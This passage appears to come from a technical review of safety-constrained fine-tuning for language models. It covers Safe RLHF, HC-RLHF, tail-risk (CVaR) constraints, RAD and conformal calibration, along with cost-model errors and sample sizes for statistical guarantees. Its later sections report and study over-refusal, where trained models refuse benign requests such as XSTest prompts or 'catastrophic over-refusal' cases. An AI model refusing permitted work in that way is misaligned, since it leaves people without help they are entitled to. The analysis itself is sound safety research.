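Each step of the method took 282 milliseconds, about twice as long as plain fine-tuning, because it needs a second gradient for the safety examples. SafeGrad took 2.4 times as long and AsFT 3.7 times. Entesari and Fazlyab also tried a version with an adjustable multiplier, which avoids the separate gradient. It was about as safe on the sentiment task but less safe on the other two. On maths, its harm score was 38.0%, compared with 30.3% for the main method in the same comparison.

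### What the safety examples leave out

The main limitation is that the constraint applies to a fixed set of approved responses, not to the responses the model generates. Suppose the reference model refuses a harmful prompt 98% of the time, in many different wordings, and the approved wording has a probability of 1%. If fine-tuning made the other refusals rarer but left the approved wording at 1%, the probability of a harmful answer could rise from 2% to 50% with zero measured degradation.

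An experiment with a safer reference model suggests that this matters in practice. Another defence, Antibody, produces a reference through its own safety training, and for Qwen-3.5-4B that reference had a harm score of 20.4%. When Entesari and Fazlyab applied their constraint to the fine-tuning that followed, the score rose to between 34.7% and 37.8%, depending on the task, which is about where it ended with the weaker reference. Antibody's own fine-tuning method preserved much more of the safety on the two classification tasks, but on maths the score reached 51.9%. Entesari and Fazlyab acknowledge that the likelihood of approved responses does not fully capture the extra safety. They also did not adjust their settings for the new reference. They propose scoring the model's own responses instead, which would bring the method closer to Safe RLHF and RePO.

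The tolerated failures may also all come from one kind of prompt. With 5,000 safety examples and α = 5%, the chance constraint allows 250 examples to exceed the threshold. If questions about self-harm made up 5% of the dataset, the model could fail on every one of them. The ramp would allow far fewer large failures, about 12 with a degradation of 2, but those 12 could still all be of one kind. A separate limit for each category of harm would address this.

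### A safety test on held-out data

Chittepu and colleagues address a different uncertainty, that a model trained with Safe RLHF may appear to meet its limit only because of the particular prompts and responses sampled. Their method, High-Confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF), adds a test that a model must pass before the algorithm returns it.

The method is one of the Seldonian algorithms, which must have at most a chosen probability δ of returning a model that breaks its limit. They can also return "No Solution Found", which counts as safe by definition, although a developer might then go back to a less safe base model.

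HC-RLHF first splits its prompts into a training set and a test set. It trains the model on the first set under a deliberately pessimistic constraint:

(average cost) + K·(standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ,

where τ is now the limit on the average cost, at or below zero. K depends on δ, the batch size and the size of the test set. With δ = 0.1, 4,000 test prompts and the 128 responses that four processors handle in each step, K comes to about 0.50. If costs have a standard deviation of 10, the average cost has to be about 5 below the limit.

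The final test is much less demanding. It scores the model's responses to the m test prompts and accepts the model if

(average cost) + t·(standard deviation)/√m ≤ τ,

where t comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 1.28 here. With 4,000 prompts and a standard deviation of 10, the margin is only 0.2. With a limit of zero, a model with a measured average of −0.3 passes and one with −0.1 does not. The training constraint is thus about 25 times as cautious as the test requires, mostly to allow for noise in small batches.

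Pessimism during training also reduces safety compensation, because including the standard deviation in the constraint puts more weight on lowering the cost of responses far above the average than on making safe responses safer. At K = 0.50, a response one standard deviation above the average receives three times as much pressure to lower its cost as one that far below it. The pressure disappears about two standard deviations below the average.

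### What the guarantee covers

Under the theorem, the algorithm has at most a δ probability of returning a model whose average cost exceeds the limit. This guarantee covers only the average over all prompts and responses, so it permits the same safety compensation as Safe RLHF's constraint. In the two-prompt example, the model trained on reward alone has an average cost of −0.72 and a standard deviation of about 4.2. With 4,000 test prompts, the upper bound on its average cost would be about −0.63, so it would pass a test with a limit of zero even though it answers the harmful prompt 88% of the time. The pessimistic training constraint would have pushed the model to do better, but the guarantee does not depend on that constraint.

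The theorem also does not give the probability that a returned model is unsafe. If training always produced models slightly over the limit, the test would reject at least 90% of them, but every model that passed would still be over the limit. Repeating the procedure until a model passes would also weaken the guarantee. *C-SafeGen* faces a similar problem when it certifies many configurations at once, and handles it by dividing δ among them.

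The proof assumes that the average of the test costs follows a normal distribution, which is reasonable with thousands of prompts. Hoeffding's inequality does not need this assumption but requires bounded costs. If costs lay between −20 and +20, using it would raise the margin from 0.2 to about 0.7. The assumption that users send the same mix of prompts as the test set is harder to defend. Chittepu and colleagues note that harmful prompts may become more common after release and that users may rephrase requests to evade detection.

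The limit is also poorly defined. Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model only on rankings, without the safety labels that Dai and colleagues used to fix the zero point. A cost of zero therefore no longer marks the border between safe and unsafe, and a statistically sound test can still certify a number with no clear meaning. Pandit and colleagues object that comparisons can push a safe response above zero in Safe RLHF's cost model. That objection applies in full here because there are no labels to counter the effect.

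### Results on three small models

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B with both HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF, using the same reward and cost models. The cost model classified at least 97% of HC-RLHF's responses as safe for each of the three language models. When both methods gave safe responses to a prompt, HC-RLHF's response had the higher reward 70% of the time for Llama3.2-3B and 92% of the time for Qwen2.5-3B.

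GPT-4o-mini also compared the two methods on 100 test prompts. For harmlessness, it preferred HC-RLHF to Safe RLHF by 46 to 29 with Llama3.2-3B and by 49 to 33 with Qwen2.5-3B, and the rest were ties. For helpfulness, it preferred HC-RLHF by 55 to 30 and 57 to 29, respectively. The harmlessness results are close enough that chance could explain part of the difference. Both methods had the same nominal limit, but HC-RLHF's pessimistic constraint made its effective limit stricter, so Safe RLHF with a stricter limit might have done as well on harmlessness.

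To check the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B with resampled training sets of 1,000 prompts, a limit of zero and δ = 0.1. None of the 30 models exceeded the limit on a large held-out dataset. Thirty trials without a failure are just enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 10%. But every model also passed the safety test, so the experiment did not check whether the test rejects unsafe models.

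They then trained Llama3.2-3B with each method, once at each of five limits on average cost, from 0 down to −12. HC-RLHF met all five. Safe RLHF met the limits of 0, −4 and −7 but not −9 or −12. Training that aims well below its limit would be expected to do better, and one run per limit cannot show how often either method fails.

The safety test does not depend on how a model was trained, as long as the test data was not used in training, so a developer could apply it to a model from Safe RLHF, RePO or SafeDPO. Replacing the cost with an indicator of whether each response is unsafe would also turn it into a test of the safety rate. This rate is still an average over prompts and responses, but a very safe response counts the same as a barely safe one, so its extra safety cannot offset an unsafe response.

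## Constraints on the worst part of the cost distribution

A chance constraint does not account for how harmful each unsafe response is, and a limit on average cost lets safe responses offset harmful ones. Financial risk managers often limit the average of the worst outcomes instead, and several groups have applied this idea to language models.

### Quantiles and conditional value at risk

Suppose a model gives ten responses with these costs, in order:

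−8, −7, −6, −6, −5, −4, −3, −1, +4, +12.

The mean is −2.4, which meets a limit of zero, although two of the ten responses are unsafe.

A quantile is the cost that a given share of responses stays at or below. The 80% quantile here is −1, because eight of the ten responses have a cost of −1 or less, and the 90% quantile is +4. In finance, a quantile of losses is called the value at risk (VaR). It marks where the tail begins but does not depend on how large the costs beyond that point are. If the worst response had a cost of +20 instead of +12, the 90% quantile would still be +4, and the mean would still look acceptable at −1.6.

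Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean cost of the worst share α of responses. For the worst 20% in the list it is (4 + 12)/2 = 8, and it would rise to 12 if the worst response cost +20. For the worst half it is 1.6, and for all ten responses it is the ordinary mean. (Some papers write the worst 10% as α = 0.1 and others as α = 0.9.)

If the CVaR of the worst 10% of responses is at most zero, fewer than 10% of responses can be unsafe. Otherwise, every response in the worst tenth would have a positive cost, and their average would be positive. Unlike the bounds for an ordinary average, this bound doesn't depend on how negative the safest responses' costs are. A mildly safe response can still offset an unsafe one if both fall in the worst tenth, but the safer responses outside it cannot.

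Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula from 2000 makes CVaR easier to optimise:

CVaR(C) = min over t of t + E[max(C − t, 0)]/α.

The best t is the quantile where the tail begins, which is −1 for the worst 20% of the list. The average excess over −1 is (5 + 13)/10 = 1.8, and −1 + 1.8/0.2 gives 8 again. No other t gives a lower value, so a badly chosen t can only make a limit stricter. At t = 0, the excess is the rectified cost that RePO penalises. The ramp constraint of Entesari and Fazlyab also fixes t at zero, and limits the CVaR of the worst 5% of degradations to 0.1.

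For a given t, the best policy follows the usual formula with the score R − λ·max(C − t, 0)/α. In the two-prompt example, limiting the CVaR of the worst 10% to zero gives t = −4. The model then answers the harmful prompt 10% of the time instead of 88%, and still answers the benign one 88% of the time. Harmful answers make up 5% of all responses, which is half of the worst 10%, and benign answers with cost −4 make up the other half.

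Controlling the tail can be difficult in practice. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested five standard constrained reinforcement learning algorithms on simulated robots, with a cost budget of 25 per episode. Across three navigation tasks, the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of these policies also had a mean cost above the budget, so checking the mean would have been enough to detect a problem. The exception had a mean cost of 19, which is within the budget, but its worst 10% of episodes averaged 139.

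Tightening the constraints on a navigation task pushed the robots' reward towards zero, but the cost of the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130. On two locomotion tasks, several methods brought the cost of the worst episodes within budget and kept reward high. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that constraining the worst episodes works when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. If the same is true of language models, limiting the worst costs should reduce reward only slightly on prompts that have safe and useful answers.

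### Training on the worst responses in a batch

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) presented an early application to language models, *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, at NeurIPS in 2024. They object to Safe RLHF's constraint because good scores can offset bad ones. Their method, RA-RLHF, scores each response with a single reward, without a separate cost model, and updates the language model only on the lowest-scoring responses in each batch.

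Training on only the worst responses from the start would leave the model with few examples of success to learn from. RA-RLHF therefore starts with a model fine-tuned on positive text and trains on whole batches at first. It then gradually discards the better responses until only the worst share α of each batch remains.

Chaudhary and colleagues mainly tested GPT-2 (117 million parameters) on continuing film reviews positively and online comments without toxicity. On the most negative review prompts, the average sentiment score was −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after RA-RLHF. The spread across three training seeds was 0.37 and 0.51 respectively, so the gain is noisy. Scores on the most toxic prompts of two other datasets also improved, from 1.69 to 2.06 and from 2.56 to 2.83. With GPT-J (6 billion parameters), the review score rose from −1.51 to −1.11 in a single run.

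The improvement came with slightly less fluent text. Perplexity, which measures how unlikely a reference text is under a model, rose from 44.3 to 47.4 for GPT-2. Training on a smaller worst share raised both the reward and the perplexity further.

The tail in these results consists of the hardest prompts, rather than the worst responses to each prompt. Selection during training mixes the two, since a response can land at the bottom of a batch if its prompt was toxic or if the model happened to produce a bad continuation.

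### Comparing whole cost distributions

In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) constrain the whole cost distribution relative to the reference model's. Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), builds on first-order stochastic dominance, under which the new model counts as safer only if its cost is no higher than the reference model's at any quantile. For example, neither its median cost nor its 99% quantile can exceed the reference model's. A model therefore fails the criterion if its worst responses get worse, even if its safe responses get safer.

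Two models often fail to dominate each other in either direction, so RAD uses a number in place of the strict criterion. With Q(q) as the cost at quantile q, the constraint is

G = ∫ w(q)·max(Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q), 0) dq ≥ κ,

where the integral runs over q from 0 to 1, the weights w(q) average to 1, and κ is the required improvement.

The weights determine which part of the distribution matters. If the new model is no worse at any quantile, G is the reduction in mean cost when the weights are equal, and the reduction in the CVaR of the worst 10% when the weight is 10 on the top tenth of quantiles and zero elsewhere. Weights such as w(q) = 2q, which rise steadily towards the worst costs, lie between these two. A weighted average of quantiles whose weights never decrease as outcomes get worse is called a spectral risk measure. On the list of ten costs, the weights 2q give +0.52, which is above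 the limit, while the mean of −2.4 satisfies it. Entropic risk also emphasises large costs, but it is not a spectral risk measure.

G counts only the quantiles at which the new model improves. Suppose a new model lowers each of the eight safe costs in the list by 15 but raises the two unsafe costs by 10. With equal weights, G is 12, so the model passes at κ = 10, the value Chittepu and colleagues use, even though its unsafe responses have become more harmful. With all the weight on the worst tenth, G is zero and the model fails.

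The equal-weight version is no stricter than Safe RLHF's limit. G is never smaller than the reduction in mean cost, so any model that lowers its mean by κ also satisfies this version of RAD. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the chosen risk measure falls by at least κ minus the weighted total by which other quantiles worsen. They note that this total typically approaches zero near the end of training. Even then, the guarantee is relative to the reference model. If that model's worst tenth of responses has an average cost of +15, a reduction of 10 still leaves an average of +5.

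### How optimal transport makes the constraint trainable

Training requires knowing how G changes when the model changes. Chittepu and colleagues compute G as an optimal transport problem, which finds the way to turn one distribution into another with the smallest total penalty. Here, the penalty for matching a new response of cost x with a reference response of cost y is max(y − x, 0).

For example, suppose the new model's costs are −8 and +2 and the reference model's are −2 and +4. Matching them in order gives charges of 6 and 2, an average of 4. Matching them crosswise gives 12 and 0, an average of 6. Matching in order never gives a higher average than any other matching, so the minimum average charge equals G with equal weights.

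The best matching can change abruptly when costs shift slightly. RAD therefore adds an entropy term that spreads each response's match over several partners, so the matching changes smoothly with the costs. Sinkhorn's algorithm solves the modified problem by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of a table of matches.

The resulting update adds a bonus to each response's reward. Apart from the smoothing, the bonus equals λ times the weight on the improved quantiles that lie at or above the response's cost. It therefore depends on how the response's cost ranks, not directly on how far that cost is below zero. With CVaR weights, every response below the 90% quantile gets the same bonus, so an extremely safe response gets no larger a bonus than a moderately safe one. This useful property comes from an approximation. The exact gradient would also divide by the density of costs at each quantile,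 but RAD omits this step because the density is unknown.

### RAD compared with Safe RLHF

Chittepu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on the Alpaca instructions and used the resulting supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model as both the starting point and the reference. Its average cost was close to zero, so they gave Safe RLHF a limit of −10 to match RAD's κ. They trained with seven weightings and three seeds.

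The table shows the share of responses to BeaverTails test prompts that the cost model scored as safe. It also shows comparisons on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. In each comparison, GPT-4o-mini judged which of two responses was less harmful. The power, exponential and Wang weights all increase as costs get worse, each along a different curve.

| Training | Safe responses | Preferred to Safe RLHF | Tie | Safe RLHF preferred |
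|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 55% | 11.5% | 20.4% | 68.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 22.2% | 39.8% |
| RAD, 90% quantile only | 88% | 39.6% | 28.6% | 31.8% |
| RAD, CVaR of worst 10% | 97% | 28.6% | 46.5% | 24.9% |
| RAD, linear weights | 94% | 34.2% | 37.0% | 28.9% |
| RAD, Wang weights | 96% | 24.7% | 49.7% | 25.5% |
| RAD, power weights | 96% | 30.4% | 48.9% | 20.7% |
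| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28.0% | 52.2% | 19.9% |

The paper claims that RAD models consistently give more safe responses than the baselines, but two of the seven versions fell below Safe RLHF. The results fit the theory better than the claim does, because equal weights performed about as well as Safe RLHF, while most weightings that emphasise the tail did better.

The CVaR version gives the clearest evidence that average cost and tail cost can move in opposite directions. Its average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's, but costs in the worst tenth of its distribution were lower, and more of its responses were safe. It was less helpful than Safe RLHF according to the reward model, while the equal, power, exponential and Wang versions were about as helpful.

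Safe RLHF and every version of RAD beat the SFT model by a wide margin on HarmBench. The CVaR version led Safe RLHF by less than four points, with a spread of seven or eight points between seeds. The exponential and power weights had more convincing leads of eight to ten points, although about half of those comparisons were ties.

RAD and Safe RLHF also use different reinforcement learning algorithms. RAD needs no critic, so it ran on two GPUs instead of four. Since the equal-weight version was no safer than Safe RLHF, the change in algorithm probably doesn't explain the gains. The safe shares come from the same cost model that guided training, and their absolute level is uncertain because it's unclear how that model was trained. Chittepu and colleagues describe training it on rankings alone, which would leave its zero point undefined, but also say they followed Safe RLHF's procedure, which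 includes safety labels.

### Calibrating a fixed model against human scores

A developer can also limit the worst costs without retraining the model. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that filters a model's responses with an automatic harm score and uses human ratings to set how strict the filter is. Conformal methods use held-out data to choose a setting with a statistical guarantee.

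The procedure has four steps:

1. The model generates a set of candidate responses to each calibration prompt, and people rate their harm.
2. For each possible cutoff, the method keeps the candidates whose automatic score is below it and records the worst human rating among them.
3. It estimates the CVaR of these worst ratings across prompts and adds a margin for sampling error.
4. It selects the loosest cutoff for which the estimate plus margin stays within the limit, at that cutoff and at every stricter one.

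For each prompt, the system samples responses until one scores below the cutoff. If none does, it can decline to answer, which counts as zero harm. The method records the worst rating in each set, so the guarantee holds whichever of the remaining responses the system returns.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, the CVaR of the human ratings stays within the limit. For the main version, this holds only as the number of calibration prompts grows without bound, although Chen and colleagues claim finite-sample guarantees in their introduction. Two alternative versions hold for finite samples but are more conservative. All the versions allow the automatic score to disagree with human ratings, but they require calibration prompts drawn independently from the same population as users' prompts, so the guarantee can fail if what users ask changes.

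Chen and colleagues tested the method with LLaMA 2 7B on 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, using 60% for calibration and the rest for testing. All three versions kept the CVaR on the test prompts within its limit, and the main version needed the fewest samples per answer. They used the toxicity classifier Detoxify in place of human raters, and a version of it retrained on skewed data for the automatic scores. The experiment therefore supports the statistics but provides little evidence about human judgments of harm.

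The guarantee still holds when the automatic scores are poor, but the model needs more attempts per answer. It needed fewer as the agreement between the two classifiers improved. If only one response in 20 to a prompt scores below the cutoff, the system needs 20 attempts on average.

### A pooled tail does not identify its prompts

RA-RLHF, RAD and conformal calibration all rank outcomes from different prompts together. They limit the worst part of the combined distribution without identifying which prompts it comes from.

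Suppose harmful prompts make up 5% of the mix in the two-prompt example instead of half. A model trained on reward alone still answers them 88% of the time, but these answers are now only 4.4% of all responses. The rest of the worst tenth are benign answers with a cost of −4, so the CVaR is about −0.5. This is already below a limit of zero, so the constraint doesn't change how often the model answers harmful prompts.

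The guarantee of Chen and colleagues can allow the same thing. With ratings between 0 and 1, a limit of 0.35 on the average of the worst 10% allows responses to one kind of question to get the worst possible rating every time, if such questions make up no more than 3.5% of prompts and responses to the others cause no harm. A separate tail limit for each category would reduce the problem but not remove it, as with limits on each category's average cost.

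### What a tail limit for each prompt would require

A prompt-wise version would require the CVaR of the costs to be at most zero for each prompt x separately. In the example, the model could then answer the harmful prompt at most 6% of the time, whatever the mix of prompts. At that rate, the worst 10% of its responses to that prompt would be answers with cost +4 (6% of responses) and refusals with cost −6 (4% of responses), so their average cost would be zero.

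A limit on the worst part of each prompt's cost distribution needs a separate threshold t(x) and multiplier λ(x) for every prompt. It also needs many responses per prompt, because the worst tenth of ten responses is a single response. An estimate based on ten tail responses would take 100 samples per prompt. For the 44,600 prompts in PKU-SafeRLHF, that would be about 4.5 million responses in each pass through the data, whereas RAD samples two responses per prompt.

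*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this. It computes CVaR separately for each prompt, scoring responses by reward minus the KL penalty, so the tail consists of the lowest scores. A small network predicts the threshold from the prompt and the risk level α. The network shares information between prompts, so it needs fewer samples from each one. The paper attributes the same per-prompt objective to RA-RLHF, although that method's algorithm ranks responses to different prompts against one another.

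They mainly aim to let developers choose α after training. The model receives α as an input, and a second small network uses it to blend several sets of attention parameters. Training covers five values of α from 0.1 to 0.9. The extra parameters add about 1% to the size of Pythia-70M, the 70-million-parameter model in the main experiments.

The table gives CVaR at two levels that the conditioned model was not trained on. Higher is better in every column. The safety scores are negated costs, and the review scores are probabilities of positive sentiment.

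| Model | Safety, worst 20% | Safety, worst 80% | Reviews, worst 20% | Reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| RA-RLHF, trained on worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| RA-RLHF, trained on worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| RA-RLHF, separate model for each level | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| One risk-conditioned model | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

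A single conditioned model came close to separate models trained for each level. In the review task, the RA-RLHF model trained on the worst 90% did better on the broad measure but much worse on the worst 20%, where it scored below the untrained model. These scores vary by about 0.25 between seeds, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The safety task showed no such trade-off between the tail and the broader average, and training on the worst 10% gave better results at both levels. However, the safety task scored only harmlessness, so its results would not show a loss of helpfulness or extra refusals.

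The objective averages the per-prompt CVaRs over all prompts, so a safe prompt can still offset an unsafe one. If one prompt's worst responses have an average cost of −6 and another's +4, the average is −1. To prevent this, a developer would have to limit each prompt's CVaR separately, for example with the per-example multipliers that Hounie and colleagues use.

Liu and colleagues found no generally accepted method for choosing α in any field that uses CVaR, and they leave the question open. They also warn that a user could deliberately choose a large α to make the model less cautious, and recommend that developers restrict the range of α in high-stakes uses such as medicine and law.

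## What prompt-by-prompt safety costs and how it can be checked

Replacing an average limit with a stricter one requires collecting enough responses to measure each prompt's tail. Strict constraints also depend more heavily on an accurate cost model and can make a language model less useful. Checking them takes far more tests than checking an average, and the results may not hold for untested prompts.

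### False alarms under each constraint

Suppose 1% of the training mix in the two-prompt example now consists of benign prompts for which the cost model mistakenly scores the useful answer at +0.5 instead of −4. Answering still has a reward of 2, and refusing still has a cost of −6. The mistake raises the average cost by only 0.04, so a limit of zero on the average still has no effect, and the model answers these prompts 88% of the time.

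Stricter constraints have a different effect when a benign prompt is misjudged. The table shows how often the model answers such a prompt. Where a constraint shares one multiplier across prompts, the table uses the multiplier from the earlier example.

| Policy | Answered, mistaken score +0.5 | Answered, mistaken score +3 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected-cost constraint, limit 0 | 88% | 88% |
| Expected-cost constraint, limit −5.02 | 23% | 8% |
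| Prompt-wise expected constraint, limit 0 | 88% | 67% |
| Rectified penalty, λ = 1.24 | 80% | 15% |
| Chance constraint, α = 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Every-response constraint | 0% | 0% |

The chance constraint and the every-response constraint depend only on which side of zero a score falls, so a small error that moves a score across zero does as much damage as a large one. Small errors affect the rectified penalty less, but only while λ is modest. At λ = 15, the model would answer a prompt with a mistaken score of +0.5 only 0.4% of the time.

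An average constraint tolerates false alarms only while the average is below its limit. Once the limit is tight enough to require λ = 0.494, the shared multiplier suppresses misjudged answers more than the rectified penalty does, because it penalizes them relative to refusals, which score −6.

### How often cost models are wrong

Pandit and colleagues compared their cost model with the one from Safe RLHF on 1,000 prompts. Both language models answered every prompt, both cost models scored every response, and human experts checked the responses that the cost models rated safe.

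| Responses from | Cost model | Rated safe | Confirmed safe by humans | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 | 91.5% |
| Safe RLHF | CS-RLHF | 786 | 714 | 90.8% |
| CS-RLHF | Safe RLHF | 230 | 217 | 94.3% |
| CS-RLHF | CS-RLHF | 898 | 842 | 93.8% |

The two cost models' "safe" ratings were about equally reliable, but Safe RLHF's cost model wrongly flagged many more safe responses as unsafe. At least 714 of the Safe RLHF model's responses were safe, of which its own cost model rated only 86 safe, or at most 12%. Pandit and colleagues describe their cost model as about eight times as efficient at identifying unsafe responses, but that ratio seems to come from these counts of safe ones.

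The Safe RLHF cost model's 9.4% pass rate here is hard to reconcile with Peng and colleagues' finding that it passed 90.58% of a released Safe RLHF model's responses to PKU-SafeRLHF prompts. Unfamiliar prompts or a difference in setup may explain much of the gap. Pandit and colleagues trained one of the two models compared and supplied the test prompts, so the comparison favours their model.

They found a similar gap on XSTest, a benchmark that mixes harmful prompts with benign ones that resemble them. For the Safe RLHF model's responses, human judges counted 221 correct answers to the 250 benign prompts and 179 correct refusals of the 200 harmful ones. The counts were 225 and 187 with the CS-RLHF cost model as judge, and 18 and 14 with the Safe RLHF cost model. If a cost model rates every response to a prompt as unsafe, including refusals, no response can satisfy the every-response constraint.

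Pandit and colleagues built the better cost model by retraining the last six layers of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 2,500 labeled pairs. They deliberately included safe answers with alarming vocabulary, such as lessons on ethical hacking. On a novelist's question about how a character could pick a lock, their model assigned a cost of 0.05 to a reply that advised calling a locksmith, while Safe RLHF's cost model assigned 0.80.

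Even this cost model misses some unsafe responses. Of the 898 CS-RLHF responses that it passed, humans judged 56 unsafe. A language model could therefore satisfy the constraint on every response and still give harmful answers about 6% of the time on prompts like these.

The labeling rule also determines what a strict constraint forbids. Pandit and colleagues label any response unsafe if its content could help someone cause harm, whatever the user's stated purpose, and leave intent to future work. A language model under a strict constraint would therefore refuse such information to a security teacher and a burglar alike, even if the cost model reproduced every label perfectly.

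### Refusing requests that are harmless

According to *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026), even models trained on correct safety labels may still refuse harmless requests, and existing remedies do little to explain why. Some remedies train the model to distinguish more sharply between harmful and harmless requests, and others adjust its internal activations while it answers.

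*Suan* reports "catastrophic over-refusal" for both DPO and SafeDPO. In one test, models trained with each method failed to recognize that a request for the steps to create a harmless virtual virus for educational purposes was benign. Ordinary DPO has no hard safety constraint, so a strict constraint can't be the only cause. Kim and colleagues found much milder over-refusal for SafeDPO, which refused 12.4% of benign XSTest prompts.

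*PolicyAlign* (2026) provides similar evidence. Other training-based safety methods largely reduced compliance on XSTest. PolicyAlign, which uses a written safety policy to guide the model's training on its own outputs, reduced it less. It also cut the success rate of attacks on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, to 0% on all three models tested. Both papers compare a new method with its rivals, which gives the researchers a reason to present the rivals unfavorably.

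### Comparisons across methods

Most results for strict methods come from the people who proposed them. Two later papers tested several existing methods side by side, but each also introduced its own method.

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, studied how safety training erodes general abilities. They started from Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which already refused most harmful requests, and ran each method three times. They tested the resulting models on seven safety benchmarks and seven others covering knowledge, instruction following, mathematics and code.

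The table shows three of those measures. HarmBench gives the share of harmful prompts that drew a response that GPT-4 judged harmful, so lower is better. AlpacaEval gives the win rate against Alpaca-7B on ordinary instructions, and MATH gives accuracy on high-school competition problems. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Llama HarmBench | Llama AlpacaEval | Llama MATH | Qwen HarmBench | Qwen AlpacaEval | Qwen MATH |
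|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.5 | 96.2 | 27.6 | 13.8 | 94.4 | 74.8 |
| DPO on safety labels | 5.7 | 93.6 | 22.9 | 18.3 | 94.5 | 74.3 |
| Safe RLHF | 41.3 | 52.6 | 13.2 | 32.3 | 57.0 | 44.6 |
| MoCAN | 6.8 | 95.7 | 26.8 | 17.8 | 95.3 | 75.5 |
| W-DOOR | 2.8 | 91.6 | 20.1 | 0.5 | 76.0 | 37.2 |
| NSPO | 0.2 | 93.2 | 27.1 | 0.5 | 94.3 | 75.1 |

Safe RLHF made both models less safe and much less capable. After training, the Llama model barely beat Alpaca-7B, a far weaker system. Safety compensation might explain why a model that already met its limit didn't improve, but it can't easily explain the lost mathematical ability.

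The average constraint itself probably did not cause the loss of abilities. MoCAN also limits an average, using a single multiplier estimated before DPO training, and it preserved nearly all of the models' abilities. Niu and colleagues ran Safe RLHF with the settings in its official code, which suited Alpaca-7B but may not suit newer models.

Strong pressure to refuse can reduce a model's other abilities. W-DOOR, for example, trains the model to produce safe responses to harmful prompts, with extra weight on certain tokens, while making harmful responses less likely. It nearly eliminated harmful responses on Qwen but halved the model's score on MATH.

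Niu and colleagues' own method, NSPO, protects general abilities without trading them off against safety in the objective. For each weight matrix W, they record the inputs K that it receives when the starting model processes 1,000 ordinary examples of common-sense reasoning, mathematics and code. They then remove from each safety update Δ any part that would change the matrix's output on those inputs. If ΔK = 0, then

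(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK = WK,

so the matrix treats the ordinary examples exactly as before. In practice the equality is approximate, because hardly any direction is completely unused and the method has to ignore those with little influence. Using more ordinary examples preserved abilities better but left less room for safety training.

NSPO had the lowest HarmBench scores, with little change in ability. But it protects ability only on material similar to the ordinary examples, and the seven ability benchmarks don't measure refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

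The second comparison, in *BSO*, tests SafeDPO alongside Safe RLHF, SACPO, supervised fine-tuning and the paper's new method, BSO, on Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-3B, using PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. The unified reward and cost models scored one response to each test prompt. Safe RLHF, SACPO and SafeDPO were safer but somewhat less helpful than supervised fine-tuning, while BSO improved on both measures. With DeepSeek-V4 as judge on the Llama model, SafeDPO was relatively strong on harmlessness, and Safe RLHF and SACPO fell in the middle. The results appear only in charts, so the size of the differences is uncertain.

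The same experiments vary the penalty on unsafe responses. BSO subtracts a fixed amount C from the reward of every unsafe response, like the finite penalty M in SafeDPO's derivation. BSO's derivation also shows that SafeDPO's margin Δ can be read as this penalty. In theory, a larger C can only make the best policy safer. On the 0.5-billion-parameter model, harmlessness improved as C rose from 5 to 30. At 40 and above, the model became overcautious and lost helpfulness without becoming safer.

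Neither comparison includes RePO or reports refusal rates on harmless prompts. The evidence for RePO's advantage over Safe RLHF therefore still comes from the experiments of Peng and colleagues.

### How many samples a guarantee takes

Suppose a model gives an unsafe response to one prompt with probability p. The chance that n independent responses are all safe is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 0.1%, a developer needs enough responses that a model with p = 0.1% would pass at most 5% of the time:

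0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(20)/(−ln 0.999) = 2.996/0.0010005 ≈ 2,995.

About 3,000 safe responses in a row are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that one prompt's failure rate is below 0.1%. Testing 1,000 prompts this way doesn't give the same confidence that all of them are below 0.1%, because each test has a 5% chance of passing a prompt whose failure rate is exactly 0.1%. If all 1,000 prompts had that rate, about 50 would pass.

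The Bonferroni correction handles this by dividing the permitted error among the tests. Each prompt gets an error probability of 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005, which gives

n ≥ ln(20,000)/0.0010005 ≈ 9,900 responses per prompt,

or 9.9 million in total. The number per prompt grows slowly, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of prompts. With a million prompts it would be about 16,800, but the total would reach 17 billion.

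A model also has to be far safer than the limit to pass. To have a 95% chance of producing no failures in 9.9 million responses, its average failure rate must be no higher than about one in 190 million. Allowing one failure per prompt makes the test much easier to pass, but increases the number of responses needed to about 12,500 per prompt. If every prompt had the same failure rate, that rate could then be about one in 1.25 million for the same 95% chance of passing.

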